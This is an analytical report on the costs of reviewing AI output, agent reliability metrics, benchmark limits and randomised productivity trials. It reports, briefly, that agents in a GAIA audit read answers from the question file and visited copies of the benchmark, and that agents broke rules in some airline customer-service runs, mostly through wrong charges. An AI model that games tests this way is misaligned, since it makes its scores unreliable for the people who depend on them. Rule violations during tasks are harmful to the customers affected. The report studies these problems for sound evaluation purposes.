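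GDPval's prompts supplied all the context a model needed, and GPT-5 did worse when prompts omitted some of it. If writing a full prompt took 30 minutes for each try, GPT-5's advantage with repeated tries would fall from 1.39 to 1.10 times, and GPT-5.5's from 3.0 to 2.4 times. Part of that time isn't extra, since a manager would also have to brief a human expert.

Glyph also argues that people underestimate checking time. They remember the attempt that saved four hours better than the many that each wasted ten minutes. They also miss the usual signs that someone doesn't know the subject, because AI output sounds expert even when it is wrong. The essay includes no measurements of this, but recording how long each attempt and each check takes, instead of estimating it afterwards, is an easy remedy.

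### The cost of one correct answer

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, use a simpler measure, the expected cost of getting one correct solution:

cost-of-pass = cost per attempt / success rate

A model that costs 2 cents per attempt and solves a problem one time in four has a cost-of-pass, or expected cost per correct solution, of 8 cents. If it never solves the problem, its cost-of-pass is infinite. Erol and colleagues compare this with the cost of hiring an expert, whom they assume to be almost always right, and call the lowest cost among the options the frontier cost-of-pass.

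On AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, a user who could choose between an expert and the small model Llama 3.1 8B would pay an average of $15.33 per problem. With o3-mini in place of Llama, the average fell to $2.03. Between May 2024 and February 2025, the lowest available cost of solving hard quantitative problems halved every few months. Most of the reduction came from better models. Having a model answer several times and taking the majority answer was rarely worth the extra cost.

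Cost-of-pass is the formula for repeated tries without the cost of review. GPT-5 cost about 76 cents per attempt on GDPval, so its cost-of-pass was about $1.95. Adding $86 for each review raises the cost of an acceptable deliverable to about $222. Cost-of-pass is a good guide when checking costs almost nothing, but it can be more than a hundred times too low when an expert has to judge each attempt. It also assumes that attempts are independent, and more attempts don't help if a model makes the same mistake every time.

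### When workers choose how carefully to check

So far, the amount of checking has been fixed. In practice, people decide how carefully to look, and they often don't bear the full cost of an error they miss. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who chooses what share of tasks to delegate to AI and how much effort to put into checking the results. More effort catches more errors, with diminishing returns, and a skilled checker catches more errors for the same effort. When the worker catches an error, they redo the task themselves. The chance that a delegated task succeeds is then

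AI's success rate + (1 − AI's success rate) × share of errors caught × worker's success rate

In the paper's worked example, the AI succeeds 65% of the time and the worker 75%. The worker has to catch 38% of the AI's errors just to do as well as they would by hand.

The example measures payoffs in arbitrary units. Success is worth 14 units more than failure to the worker and 26 more to the employer. Each unit of effort the worker spends also lowers the employer's payoff by 0.3 units. One worker is so bad at checking that it isn't worth doing, and spends 2 units of effort on a task done by hand. Delegating without checks lowers the success rate by 10 percentage points, so the worker loses 1.4 units from the extra failures but saves 2 units of effort, for a net gain of 0.6. The employer loses 2.6 units from the extra failures and recovers only 0.6 from the saved effort, for a net loss of 2.

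This worker already knows exactly how accurate the AI is, so training staff to have realistic expectations of AI wouldn't solve the problem. The employer loses because it has more at stake in each task than the worker does. In the model, workers who overestimate the AI delegate more, and the employer loses in more cases.

Small differences between workers can also lead to very different behaviour. The worker's payoff changes linearly with the share of tasks they delegate, so the best share is almost always all or nothing. For example, a faster worker, for whom a task takes 1 unit by hand, does best by doing every task by hand if their checking skill is 0.35 on the model's scale. At 0.36, delegating and checking becomes very slightly better, so the worker delegates everything. They then catch about 35% of the AI's errors, and their success rate falls from 75% to 74.3%, so the improvement in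 checking skill leaves the employer slightly worse off.

The switch to using outputs with no checks at all can be just as sudden. Poor checkers switch when doing a task by hand costs more than 1.4 units, the loss from the AI's extra errors. Raising the cost from 1.39 to 1.41 units therefore moves a worker from doing every task by hand to delegating every task and checking none. A better AI system can trigger the same switch. If the AI's success rate rises from 65% to 70%, the threshold falls to 0.7 units. A poor checker whose tasks cost 1 unit by hand then delegates them all without checking, and their success rate drops from 75% to 70%.

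The all-or-nothing switch depends on the model's straight-line assumption. When Huang and colleagues added a cost that rises faster as workers delegate more, the switch became gradual, but employers could still lose. The model also leaves out false alarms, in which a worker rejects a correct output and wastes time redoing it.

Huang and colleagues used data on one clinician's chest X-ray diagnoses to show how an employer could estimate these quantities. The clinician working alone got 44.7% of cases completely right, the AI got 36.8%, and the clinician with access to the AI's output got 39.5%. Having the AI's output cut the time per case by about a third. In the model, these figures imply that the clinician caught only 9% of the AI's errors. But there were only 38 cases, and the clinician got just two more right alone than with AI, so the example illustrates the method but is weak evidence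 about whether AI helps clinicians.

In the model, an employer that can observe checking can pay workers directly for it, which makes checking worthwhile for more workers and reduces the number of cases in which the employer loses. Paying more for success helps with some workers but can backfire with others. When training in checking and training in speed cost the same, training in checking is usually the cheaper way to bring a worker up to standard.

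### Longer outputs need more checks

Checking is also harder when an output makes many separate claims and reviewers have time to check only some of them. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, calculate how much a partial check is worth. A reviewer picks b of a document's n claims at random and passes the document if they are all true. If f of the claims are false, the chance that it passes anyway is

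q = C(n − f, b) / C(n, b)

where C(n, b) is the number of ways to choose b claims out of n. If the reviewer thought beforehand that the document had a chance p of containing no false claims, that chance after a pass is

p / (p + (1 − p)q)

Suppose p is 50% and a flawed document contains two false claims. Checking 5 of 10 claims lets 22% of flawed documents through, so a reviewer who finds no false claims can be 82% confident that the document is sound. Checking 5 of 80 claims lets 88% of flawed documents through, so finding no false claims raises the reviewer's confidence only from 50% to 53%. To be at least 80% confident, the reviewer has to check 5 claims in the 10-claim document and 40 in the 80-claim document. For at least 90% confidence, the reviewer has to check 7 and 53 claims, respectively.

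The confidence a reviewer needs depends on the stakes, as break-even accuracy does. If publishing a flawed document does four times as much harm as publishing a sound one does good, the reviewer needs to be 80% confident. Five successful checks would then justify publishing the short document but not the long one. Yet the long document is more likely to pass. In simulations with claims from a fact-checking dataset, the share of all documents that passed five checks rose from 61% for those with 10 claims to 94% for those with 80, so a company that tracked its pass rate would think quality had improved as its documents got longer.

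The size of the effect depends on errors staying rare as documents grow. When a fifth of the claims in flawed documents were false, five checks still gave 76% confidence at 80 claims. The calculation also favors long documents by assuming they have the same 50% chance of being flawless as short ones. If each claim instead had an independent 1% chance of being false, a 10-claim document would have a 90% chance of being flawless before any checks, and an 80-claim document only a 45% chance. A reviewer would have to check 58 of the 80 claims and find them all true to be 80% sure that the whole document was flawless.

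Bańka and Chudziak also assume that the reviewer never misjudges a claim and that all claims matter equally. A real reviewer will make some mistakes, which weakens a pass further. But a real reviewer can also choose what to check. A lawyer with an hour to review a 35-page contract would start with the clauses that determine where and how the client can enforce it, and would learn more than by checking a random sample of the same size.

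### Checking as the scarce input

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that checking will limit what the whole economy gains from AI. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow, while the cost of verifying it depends on an expert's wage and experience, and on how long a mistake takes to show. A programmer sees some errors within milliseconds, but an investor may wait years to learn that a decision was bad.

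AI adds to useful output only on tasks where the costs of doing the work with AI and of checking it are both low enough. Catalini and colleagues expect the range of tasks that AI can do cheaply to grow faster than the range that people can afford to check, which would make expert checking the scarce input. They also think the supply of expert checkers could shrink, because people learn to check work by first doing the routine tasks that AI is taking over.

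When checking is too expensive, they expect firms that bear little of the loss from errors to use AI outputs unchecked rather than not use them. The same happens in Huang and colleagues' model, except that the loss here falls on customers or the public instead of the employer. Making firms liable for errors would give them a reason to check more.

This theoretical argument assumes how the costs will change instead of measuring them. The GDPval figures fit it, since review rose from 30% to 62% of the expected time as models improved. But that rise depends on a review still taking 109 minutes, and reviewers may get faster with practice or when outputs contain fewer obvious faults.

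Automated checks could weaken the argument more. A unit test is a small program that checks whether software gives the expected result, and a proof checker confirms that each step of a mathematical proof follows from earlier ones. Catalini and colleagues accept that once a machine can run a check, the check no longer uses scarce human time. If automated checks cut the review of a GDPval task to 10 minutes, the break-even win rate would fall to about 4%, so even a system that usually fails could be worth using. With reviews that short, GPT-5.5 would make an expert more than five times as fast with one try.

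GDPval gives some idea of how much automated checks could help in office work. Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to convert its files to images and inspect them before submitting. This removed the stray black squares that had appeared in more than half of its PDFs, and it raised the win rate by 5 percentage points. But 64% of its PowerPoint files still had serious formatting errors, down from 86%. An automated grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, close to the 71% rate at which experts agreed with each other. The grader could replace some expert grading, but because experts often disagree, matching their judgments doesn't guarantee that a deliverable is good.

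Using one AI system to check another is riskier than it looks because both may miss the same kinds of errors. Suppose a system makes errors in 10% of outputs. If a second system misses a fifth of those errors, regardless of their kind, 2% of outputs will still contain an error. But if half of the errors are of a kind that neither system can detect, and the second system misses a fifth of the rest, 6% of outputs will still contain an error.

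Tests and proof checkers don't have this problem in the same form, but people still have to decide what the tests and proof checkers should check. A proof checker can confirm a valid proof of a theorem that isn't the one the user needed, and a program can pass every test and still fail in a situation nobody thought to test.

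## What reliability data contribute

The calculations so far take a system's error rate as given. Some also assume that retrying a failed task is worthwhile, or that someone can identify doubtful outputs. Testers can measure the error rate and check both assumptions before deployment by running the system many times on tasks with known answers.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve measures of reliability for AI agents, systems that use tools and take actions as well as write text. The approach comes from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill people. The measures fall into four dimensions. Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task. Robustness is whether it copes with changes in wording, data formats or tools. Predictability is whether its stated confidence shows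 when it is likely to fail. Safety is how often it breaks rules and how much harm results.

The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file reading and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. Other researchers had found mistakes in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the study used the remaining 26.

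Each agent did every task five times. The team also reworded requests to look like hurried typing, injected faults into a fifth of tool calls, and changed the format of the data. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Another model, GPT-4o, judged whether the agent had broken any rules.

The table lists GPT-5.5's scores from two pages of Princeton HAL's public dashboard, *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and the *Benchmark* page for GAIA. All scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The last column shows which part of a payoff calculation each measure helps to estimate.

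| Dimension | Measure | τ-bench | GAIA | What it helps to estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome each time | 0.83 | 0.60 | Whether a retry is worth its cost |
| Consistency | Same kinds of steps | 0.88 | 0.71 | Time needed to check the work |
| Consistency | Same order of steps | 0.82 | 0.53 | Time needed to check the work |
| Consistency | Same cost and time | 0.84 | 0.61 | Running costs and delay |
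| Robustness | Tool failures | 1.00 | 1.00 | Success rate in one's own conditions |
| Robustness | Changed formats | 0.92 | 0.96 | Success rate in one's own conditions |
| Robustness | Reworded requests | 1.00 | 0.91 | Success rate in one's own conditions |
| Predictability | Calibration | 0.89 | 0.88 | Where to set a confidence threshold |
| Predictability | Discrimination | 0.72 | 0.76 | Which outputs to check |
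| Predictability | Brier score | 0.84 | 0.80 | Overall quality of the confidence ratings |
| Safety | Compliance with rules | 0.94 | 0.99 | How often violations occur |
| Safety | Harm severity | 0.40 | 0.50 | Size of the losses |

### Consistency and retries

If an agent succeeds in a share s of its runs on a task, then

outcome consistency = average of (2s − 1)² over all tasks

A task on which the agent succeeds in all five runs, or in none, scores 1. Four successes out of five score 0.36, and three out of five score 0.04. According to Princeton HAL's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, an early version of the paper used a formula that gave 0 to every task with mixed results. Figures from that version therefore aren't comparable with these.

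With only five runs per task, an agent that succeeded at random half the time would still average 0.2, above the bottom of the scale, because on some tasks four or all five runs would have the same outcome by luck. GPT-5.5's 0.60 on GAIA is therefore only halfway between random success and perfect consistency.

How much retries help depends on an agent's consistency as well as its accuracy. Suppose a steady agent always succeeds on six tasks out of ten and always fails on the other four, while an erratic agent has a 60% chance of success on every try at any task. Retrying the steady agent wastes money because the result never changes. Three tries with the erratic agent produce at least one success 94% of the time, which is useful if someone can recognise the good output with little effort. GDPval's formula for repeated tries assumes an erratic agent.

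The erratic agent is worse for unattended work. Given the same task five times, it gets all five right only 8% of the time. The steady agent's failures are also easier to manage, because a company can find out which tasks that agent fails on and give those to people.

Consistency of cost and running time affects the budget rather than the success rate. GPT-5.5 scored 0.61 for this consistency on GAIA, which means its cost and running time typically varied by about half their average when it repeated a task. For most models, both were less predictable on harder questions.

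### Using confidence to choose what to check

To measure calibration, testers sort outputs into groups by stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its success rate:

calibration score = 1 − Σ (share of outputs in the group × |success rate − average confidence|)

Suppose an agent assigns 90% confidence to 60 outputs, of which 75% are right, and 60% confidence to 40 outputs, of which 50% are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 15 and 10 points, so the score is 1 − (0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10), or 0.87. A user who needs 85% accuracy to break even would accept the outputs marked 90% and lose money on them, even though the score looks respectable.

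Discrimination is whether right outputs get higher confidence than wrong ones. Testers pair every right output with every wrong one:

discrimination = pairs in which the right output has the higher confidence / all pairs

For example, three correct outputs might have confidence of 90%, 80% and 60%, and two incorrect ones 70% and 50%. There are six ways to pair a correct output with an incorrect one, and the correct output has the higher confidence in five of them, so discrimination is 0.83. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. This measure combines the hit rates and false alarm rates from the cost-loss model across every possible threshold for flagging an output.

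Brier scores penalise both kinds of fault. With confidence written as a fraction, and the outcome as 1 for a right output and 0 for a wrong one,

Brier score = 1 − average of (confidence − outcome)²

For the same five outputs, the squared gaps are 0.01, 0.04, 0.16, 0.49 and 0.25. They average 0.19, so the score is 0.81. (Forecasters usually report the 0.19, where lower is better.)

Better discrimination lets a team find more errors with a limited amount of checking. Suppose a team can check 30 of every 100 outputs. GPT-5.5 was right 79.5% of the time on τ-bench, so about 20 of the 100 would be wrong. Checking 30 at random would find about six of those errors. Checking the 30 with the lowest confidence would find about 11, if discrimination is 0.72 and the confidence ratings of right and wrong outputs follow bell curves of equal width.

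Gemini 3.5 Flash was slightly more accurate on the same tasks, at 80.8%, but Princeton HAL's *Provider* page for Google lists its discrimination as 0.52. The same 30 checks would leave about 13 errors per hundred outputs, compared with about nine for GPT-5.5. These estimates are rough because τ-bench has only 26 usable tasks, but they show how a team that checks doubtful outputs could end up with fewer errors by using the less accurate model.

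Rabanser and colleagues use the Brier score alone as their overall measure of predictability, so that measure partly reflects accuracy. An agent that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence scores 0.76, while one that is right 80% of the time and always states 80% scores 0.84, though neither agent's ratings help in choosing what to check. GPT-5.5's Brier score on τ-bench was 0.844, barely above the 0.837 it would have got by stating 79.5% every time. Princeton HAL's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives the older model 0.695, well below the 0.761 it would have got with a constant rating.

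Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination has improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models got worse. A company that sees only a good calibration score could therefore end up with a model whose confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones, like a forecaster who announces a 29% chance of rain every morning in a place where it rains on 29% of days.

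### Robustness, severity and the safety score

Robustness scores divide accuracy under changed conditions by accuracy under normal ones, with a maximum of 1. Multiplying a model's accuracy by its robustness gives its success rate in the changed conditions. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 82.1% of τ-bench tasks right and had a robustness score of 0.84 for reworded requests, so it succeeded about 69% of the time when customers typed carelessly. If relying on the model required 75% accuracy to break even, it would meet that threshold on the normal test but not with careless typing.

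Most models handled failing tools and changed data formats well, but their sensitivity to wording varied widely. Wording had a larger effect on GAIA than on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an airline agent has only a few valid actions, so a small misreading does limited damage, whereas an agent searching the web can take a wrong first step and base later steps on it.

The safety score separates the frequency of violations from their severity. GPT-5.5 broke at least one rule in 6.4% of its τ-bench runs, so its compliance was 0.936. The team weighted each of these runs by its worst violation, counting 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. The average weight was 0.6, which gave GPT-5.5 a harm severity score of 1 − 0.6, or 0.4. Its safety score was 1 − 0.064 × 0.6, or 0.96.

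This has the same structure as an expected loss, but the weights don't reflect financial costs. The weights make a severe violation only four times as bad as a minor one, while a deleted database can easily cost thousands of times as much as a small billing error. A company could keep the violation rates and replace the weights with its own costs. The most common violations on τ-bench were wrong charges and refunds, which are fairly easy to price.

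Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall reliability score, which is the average of the other three dimensions. They argue that an average would hide rare disasters, such as those of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1%. GPT-5.5, for example, has an overall score of 0.89 on τ-bench, and adding safety as a fourth dimension would raise it to 0.90, even though about one run in 16 broke a rule. Rabanser and colleagues recommend treating safety as a requirement that an agent must meet regardless of its other scores.

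### Reliability rose more slowly than accuracy

Over two years of model releases, accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks while overall reliability improved only a little. The table compares newer models with older ones from the same companies.

| Models | Benchmark | Accuracy | Overall reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro | GAIA | 52.5% to 76.2% | 0.78 to 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro | τ-bench | 71.8% to 82.1% | 0.81 to 0.86 |
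| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 | τ-bench | 60.3% to 79.5% | 0.81 to 0.89 |

The two scales aren't directly comparable, because reliability started higher and had less room to rise. Robustness makes up a third of the reliability score and was already above 0.9 for both older models. A fairer comparison is how much of the remaining gap to a perfect score each new model closed. On GAIA, Gemini's errors halved, while its shortfall in reliability shrank by less than a fifth. On τ-bench, reliability barely lagged, as GPT's errors fell by 48% and its shortfall in reliability by 42%.

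The finding is therefore strongest for open-ended tasks. Princeton HAL found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced. The team ran each benchmark with only one set of surrounding software, and the newest model in the comparison dates from May 2026. Stronger models have come out since and may not follow the same trend.

Two imperfect systems can be right equally often and still need very different amounts of supervision, which is a reason to measure reliability separately from accuracy. One objection is that better models will eventually make the extra measures redundant, because a perfect system would also be perfectly consistent and could safely claim total confidence. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for perfect accuracy but point out that current agents are far from it on realistic tasks.

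A high reliability score doesn't make up for poor accuracy. One model on GAIA has an overall reliability of 0.82, the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro's, but answers only 25.7% of the questions correctly. It fails often and fairly predictably. That predictability would help someone decide which outputs to check, but few people would want to use the model's answers unchecked.

### How many clean trials a low error rate needs

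When errors are expensive, a system often needs an accuracy close to 100%, and showing that it has reached this takes many trials. If the true error rate is e, the chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − e)ⁿ. To rule out that error rate with 95% confidence, a tester needs enough successes in a row that a system this bad would manage them only 5% of the time:

(1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − e) ≈ 3/e

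The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3, and ln(1 − e) is about −e when e is small. Equivalently, after n trials with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/n.

The company answering customers' emails could tolerate an error rate of up to 4.8%, so it needs 62 trials without an error. If an error cost $20,000 instead of $200, the tolerable rate would fall to about 0.05%, and the company would need about 6,000 trials without an error. GDPval's expert reviews cost $86 each, and grading that many trials at that rate would cost more than $500,000.

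A single failure raises the number of trials needed from 62 to 98 for the email company, and from about 6,000 to about 9,500 in the more expensive case. Even a good system with a true error rate of 1%, far lower than the email company requires, has only a 54% chance of getting through 62 trials without a mistake. Testers who want a good chance of approving good systems should therefore plan for more trials than the minimum.

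Someone who only wants to maximise the expected payoff can accept less evidence than this. Their decision depends on the expected error rate, whereas the 95% bound is close to a worst case. If every error rate seemed equally likely beforehand, the expected rate after n clean trials would be 1/(n + 2). The email company would then need only 20 clean trials, or 2,000 if an error cost $20,000. The stricter standard makes more sense when a mistaken decision to rely on the system would be hard to reverse, or when the tester has reason to be pessimistic about it.

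Many benchmarks are too small to meet either standard when errors do serious harm. At 95% confidence, a perfect result on τ-bench's 26 tasks would leave an upper bound of 11% on the error rate. Running each task five times wouldn't provide 130 independent trials, because a consistent agent will mostly repeat its earlier successes and failures. A perfect result on GAIA's 165 questions would leave a bound of 1.8%, which isn't enough to support unchecked use if an error does more than about 55 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

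The bound also covers only errors that graders notice. If they miss half of all errors, the true upper bound is about twice as high.

### Why test results may not carry over

All of these calculations assume that the trials resemble the work the system will do. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a claim about reliability is meaningful only with a clear definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and documented evidence. The definition of failure alone can change the result. They count a system as successful when it recognises that it can't support a conclusion and passes the case to a person, whereas a benchmark that scores only final answers would count this as a failure.

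An obvious difference between a test and a company's own use is the mix of tasks. Suppose a system gets 98% of simple requests right and 80% of complicated ones. It would score 94.4% on a test where 80% of the requests are simple, but only 87.2% at a company where 40% are. If testers publish results for each type of task, a company can recalculate the average for its own mix, which it can't do from a single score. Accuracy can also differ greatly between benchmarks. Princeton HAL's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists accuracies of 79.5% on τ-bench and 62.8% on GAIA.

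Test prompts also tend to contain more context than ordinary requests, as GDPval's did. The rewording tests on τ-bench and GAIA don't show how much missing context matters, because the reworded requests keep all of the original information.

Graders can disagree with the people who will use the output, and in programming researchers can measure this disagreement unusually directly. SWE-bench Verified uses automated tests to check whether a model's code works on 500 problems from open-source software projects. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three of those projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches (proposed code changes) from five models, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one.

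The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. This estimate allows for the maintainers' inconsistency, which METR measured by including 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of those. After METR rescaled the results so that human patches scored 100%, the acceptance rate for AI patches was on average 24 percentage points below the benchmark score. Without the rescaling, the gap was 35 points.

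Some of the rejected patches were badly written or ignored the project's standards, while others broke other code or didn't fix the problem. Some of these failures do much more harm than others. A maintainer might tidy up a clumsy patch in a few minutes, but a patch that breaks other code could cause a loss long after someone accepts it. Even when METR counted every patch that the maintainers considered at least 80% of the way to acceptable, scores were only about half the benchmark's.

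If a model passes the tests on 70% of problems but maintainers would accept only half of those patches, its success rate is 35%, and each usable patch costs twice as much as the benchmark score implies. A company will underestimate the payoff of using AI if it compares the model's patches with those of a perfect programmer rather than a real one.

The models METR tested had only one attempt, while human programmers usually revise their work after feedback, so the result doesn't show that the models couldn't write acceptable patches. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and current ones may do better. METR also found weak evidence that acceptance was improving more slowly than benchmark scores. When it included only the best models of their time, the difference shrank by more than half and was no longer statistically significant.

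Automated graders can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that programmers often write tests to confirm one particular fix, so the tests can reject other valid solutions. METR found little of this in its sample, where only one of 27 problems had a patch that maintainers accepted after it had failed the tests. Faulty answer keys had a much larger effect on τ-bench. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 52.8% on all 50 airline tasks and 71.8% on the 26 without known mistakes.

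Leaked answers inflate scores. When Princeton's team audited its GAIA tests, it found that agents could read the correct answers in the file that held the questions, and that many went straight to websites with copies of the benchmark. The team blocked these routes before publishing its final results. A score that depends on finding the answers will not carry over to a company's own tasks, which have no answer key.

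Even results from a company's own tasks can go out of date, so Pan and colleagues advise retesting the affected parts of a system whenever its model, instructions or tools change. Newer models aren't always better at a given task. Toloka, a company that sells AI evaluations, reports in *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting* that GPT-5.6 did worse than GPT-5.5 on identical tasks with the same visible settings. Toloka ran the two models at different times and can't rule out hidden changes in how OpenAI served them, but a customer couldn't have ruled them out either. A company that had collected 62 clean trials with GPT-5.5 would have needed to start counting again after switching to GPT-5.6.

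## Measuring payoffs in randomised trials

Even up-to-date test results on the right tasks can't show what people will do with a system's outputs. Some users ignore good answers, some act on bad ones, and some spend the time they saved on checking. A randomised trial measures the combined effect of the outputs and how people use them. Researchers randomly choose who gets an AI tool, or which tasks people may use it for, so the groups differ on average only in access. The group without the tool then shows roughly what would have happened otherwise.

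### What random assignment of access estimates

In most of these trials, researchers control whether people may use an AI tool, but not whether or how they use it. They then calculate

effect of access = average outcome with access − average outcome without access

Statisticians call this the intent-to-treat effect. It averages over people who use the tool well, badly or not at all.

Suppose programmers with access to an AI tool follow a good suggestion on 60% of tasks and save 10 minutes each time. On 20% of tasks they follow a bad suggestion and lose 30 minutes, and on the other 20% they ignore the tool. The average effect of access is 0.6 × 10 − 0.2 × 30, or zero. That is the right figure for a manager deciding whether to provide the tool and let staff use it as they like. But it doesn't show whether to follow a particular suggestion, or that a quick way of spotting bad ones could save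 up to six minutes per task on average. To get closer to the effect of a single output, researchers have to randomise whether someone sees it in each case, as one team did with a risk score for judges.

Researchers can also estimate the effect of using a tool. If access changes outcomes only through use, and nobody without access uses the tool, then

effect of use = effect of access / share of people with access who use it

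Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports both the effect of access and the effect of use for a trial in Sierra Leone, where teachers built Gemini into their maths lessons for eight weeks. Access raised test scores by 0.258 standard deviations. Google had asked for 12 hours of use, and 69% of students reached that target. Google estimates that reaching it raised scores by 0.380 standard deviations, which is close to the effect of access divided by the share of students who reached 12 hours (0.258/0.69).

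This method attributes the whole gain to students who reached 12 hours and none of it to the rest. But classes averaged about 15 hours, so many students used Gemini for more than 12 hours. Google's separate estimate of 0.016 standard deviations per hour implies a gain of about 0.19 standard deviations from 12 hours. A school planning 12 hours of lessons would be wiser to expect this lower figure.

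### Randomising tasks, people or whole sites

When researchers randomise tasks, each person does some with AI and some without. Comparing people with themselves removes most of the noise from differences in ability, so a trial can work with few participants. This design can't show whether AI changes people's skills, because the same people do tasks both with and without AI.

Randomising people avoids that problem but requires more participants. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, gave 96 Google engineers the same complex programming task, with or without three AI features. They estimated that AI cut the time spent on the task by about 21%, but with a wide confidence interval.

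Randomising whole classrooms, offices or schools also captures what people do to each other, such as sharing tips or asking colleagues fewer questions. The drawback is that people at the same site tend to have similar outcomes, so each extra person there adds less information. With m people per site,

effective sample size = number of people / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where ρ measures how alike people at the same site are, from 0 to 1. The Sierra Leone trial had 1,763 students in 48 classrooms, or about 37 in each. If ρ were 0.1, they would provide only as much information as about 380 students assigned one by one.

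Trial sites can also fail to follow the plan. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) planned to randomise grades within 20 Tennessee middle schools. They had to exclude one school because its staff moved students between grades against the assignment, and another because it didn't have enough staff to run the lessons.

### METR's 2025 trial with software developers

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, ran the best-known trial that randomises tasks, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years, and paid them $150 an hour. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bug fixes, and forecast how long each would take with and without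 AI. A simulated coin flip then decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI.

The participants completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens and reported how long each task took, including any changes a reviewer asked for.

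Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The raw averages differed by 34%, but Becker and colleagues adjusted for task difficulty because the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder, judging by the forecasts developers made before the coin flip.

The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. Economists predicted a saving of 39%, and machine learning experts predicted 38%. If a task that would take 100 minutes by hand took 119 with AI, a developer who believed that AI had saved 20% of the time would think the task would have taken 149 minutes without it. The developers misjudged the effect of AI, but they were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longer, with correlations of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times.

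A slowdown is odd when people are free to ignore the tool, because someone who knew exactly when AI would help would use it only then, and access could never slow them down. The developers must therefore have used AI on tasks where it slowed them down, either by mistake or because they preferred working that way. Some said that AI made the work easier, a benefit that measuring time doesn't capture.

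Screen recordings show that when developers were allowed to use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting, waiting for the AI, reviewing its output and sitting idle. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its work. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five: excessive optimism about AI, the developers' familiarity with their projects, the projects' size and complexity, unreliable output, and unwritten knowledge that the AI lacked.

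These causes limit how widely the result applies. An expert in a familiar project has little to gain from a tool with no prior exposure to it, but a newcomer might gain a lot. Becker and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which developers using AI built a basic web server 56% faster, though that task suits AI unusually well.

The choice of outcome also mattered. Other trials have counted lines of code or pull requests (proposed code changes) and found gains. In METR's trial, developers wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour when they could use AI. Counting lines would have made a slowdown look like a large gain, although more code need not mean more finished software. METR avoided this by fixing the tasks before randomly assigning whether AI was allowed, then measuring how long each task took.

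### Why METR distrusts its follow-up

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and a broader set of projects. METR (2026) reported in February that the trial covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had also been in the first trial, AI changed the time per task by an estimated −18% (interval −38% to +9%). For the 47 new developers the estimate was −4% (interval −15% to +9%), and both intervals include zero.

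METR considers these figures a poor guide to the true effect, mainly because of who and what was missing from the trial. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. If those developers gained the most from AI, their absence makes the estimated saving too small. METR had cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably led more developers to refuse.

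Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, which had the same effect on the estimate. One avoided tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but two with AI. Suppose that developer had one such task and nine others that took two hours either way. AI would cut the total from 38 hours to 20, but if the developer withheld the 20-hour task, the trial would show no saving.

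Some developers also failed to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. If they gave up on the slowest tasks, the finished ones make work without AI look faster than it was, which again understates the time AI saves.

Running several AI agents at once could bias the estimate in either direction. A developer might give an agent a task that takes it an hour and work on something else while it runs. Reporting the full hour would overstate the time spent and understate the saving. Reporting only the few minutes spent typing instructions would overstate the saving, because it leaves out the time spent checking on the agent and switching between tasks. METR says these times are unreliable but doesn't say which error was more common.

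Differences in quality could also bias the estimate in either direction. Some developers told METR that they wrote more or fewer tests, or better or worse code, depending on whether they could use AI. Comparing times understates the payoff if AI led to more thorough work and overstates it if AI led to sloppier work.

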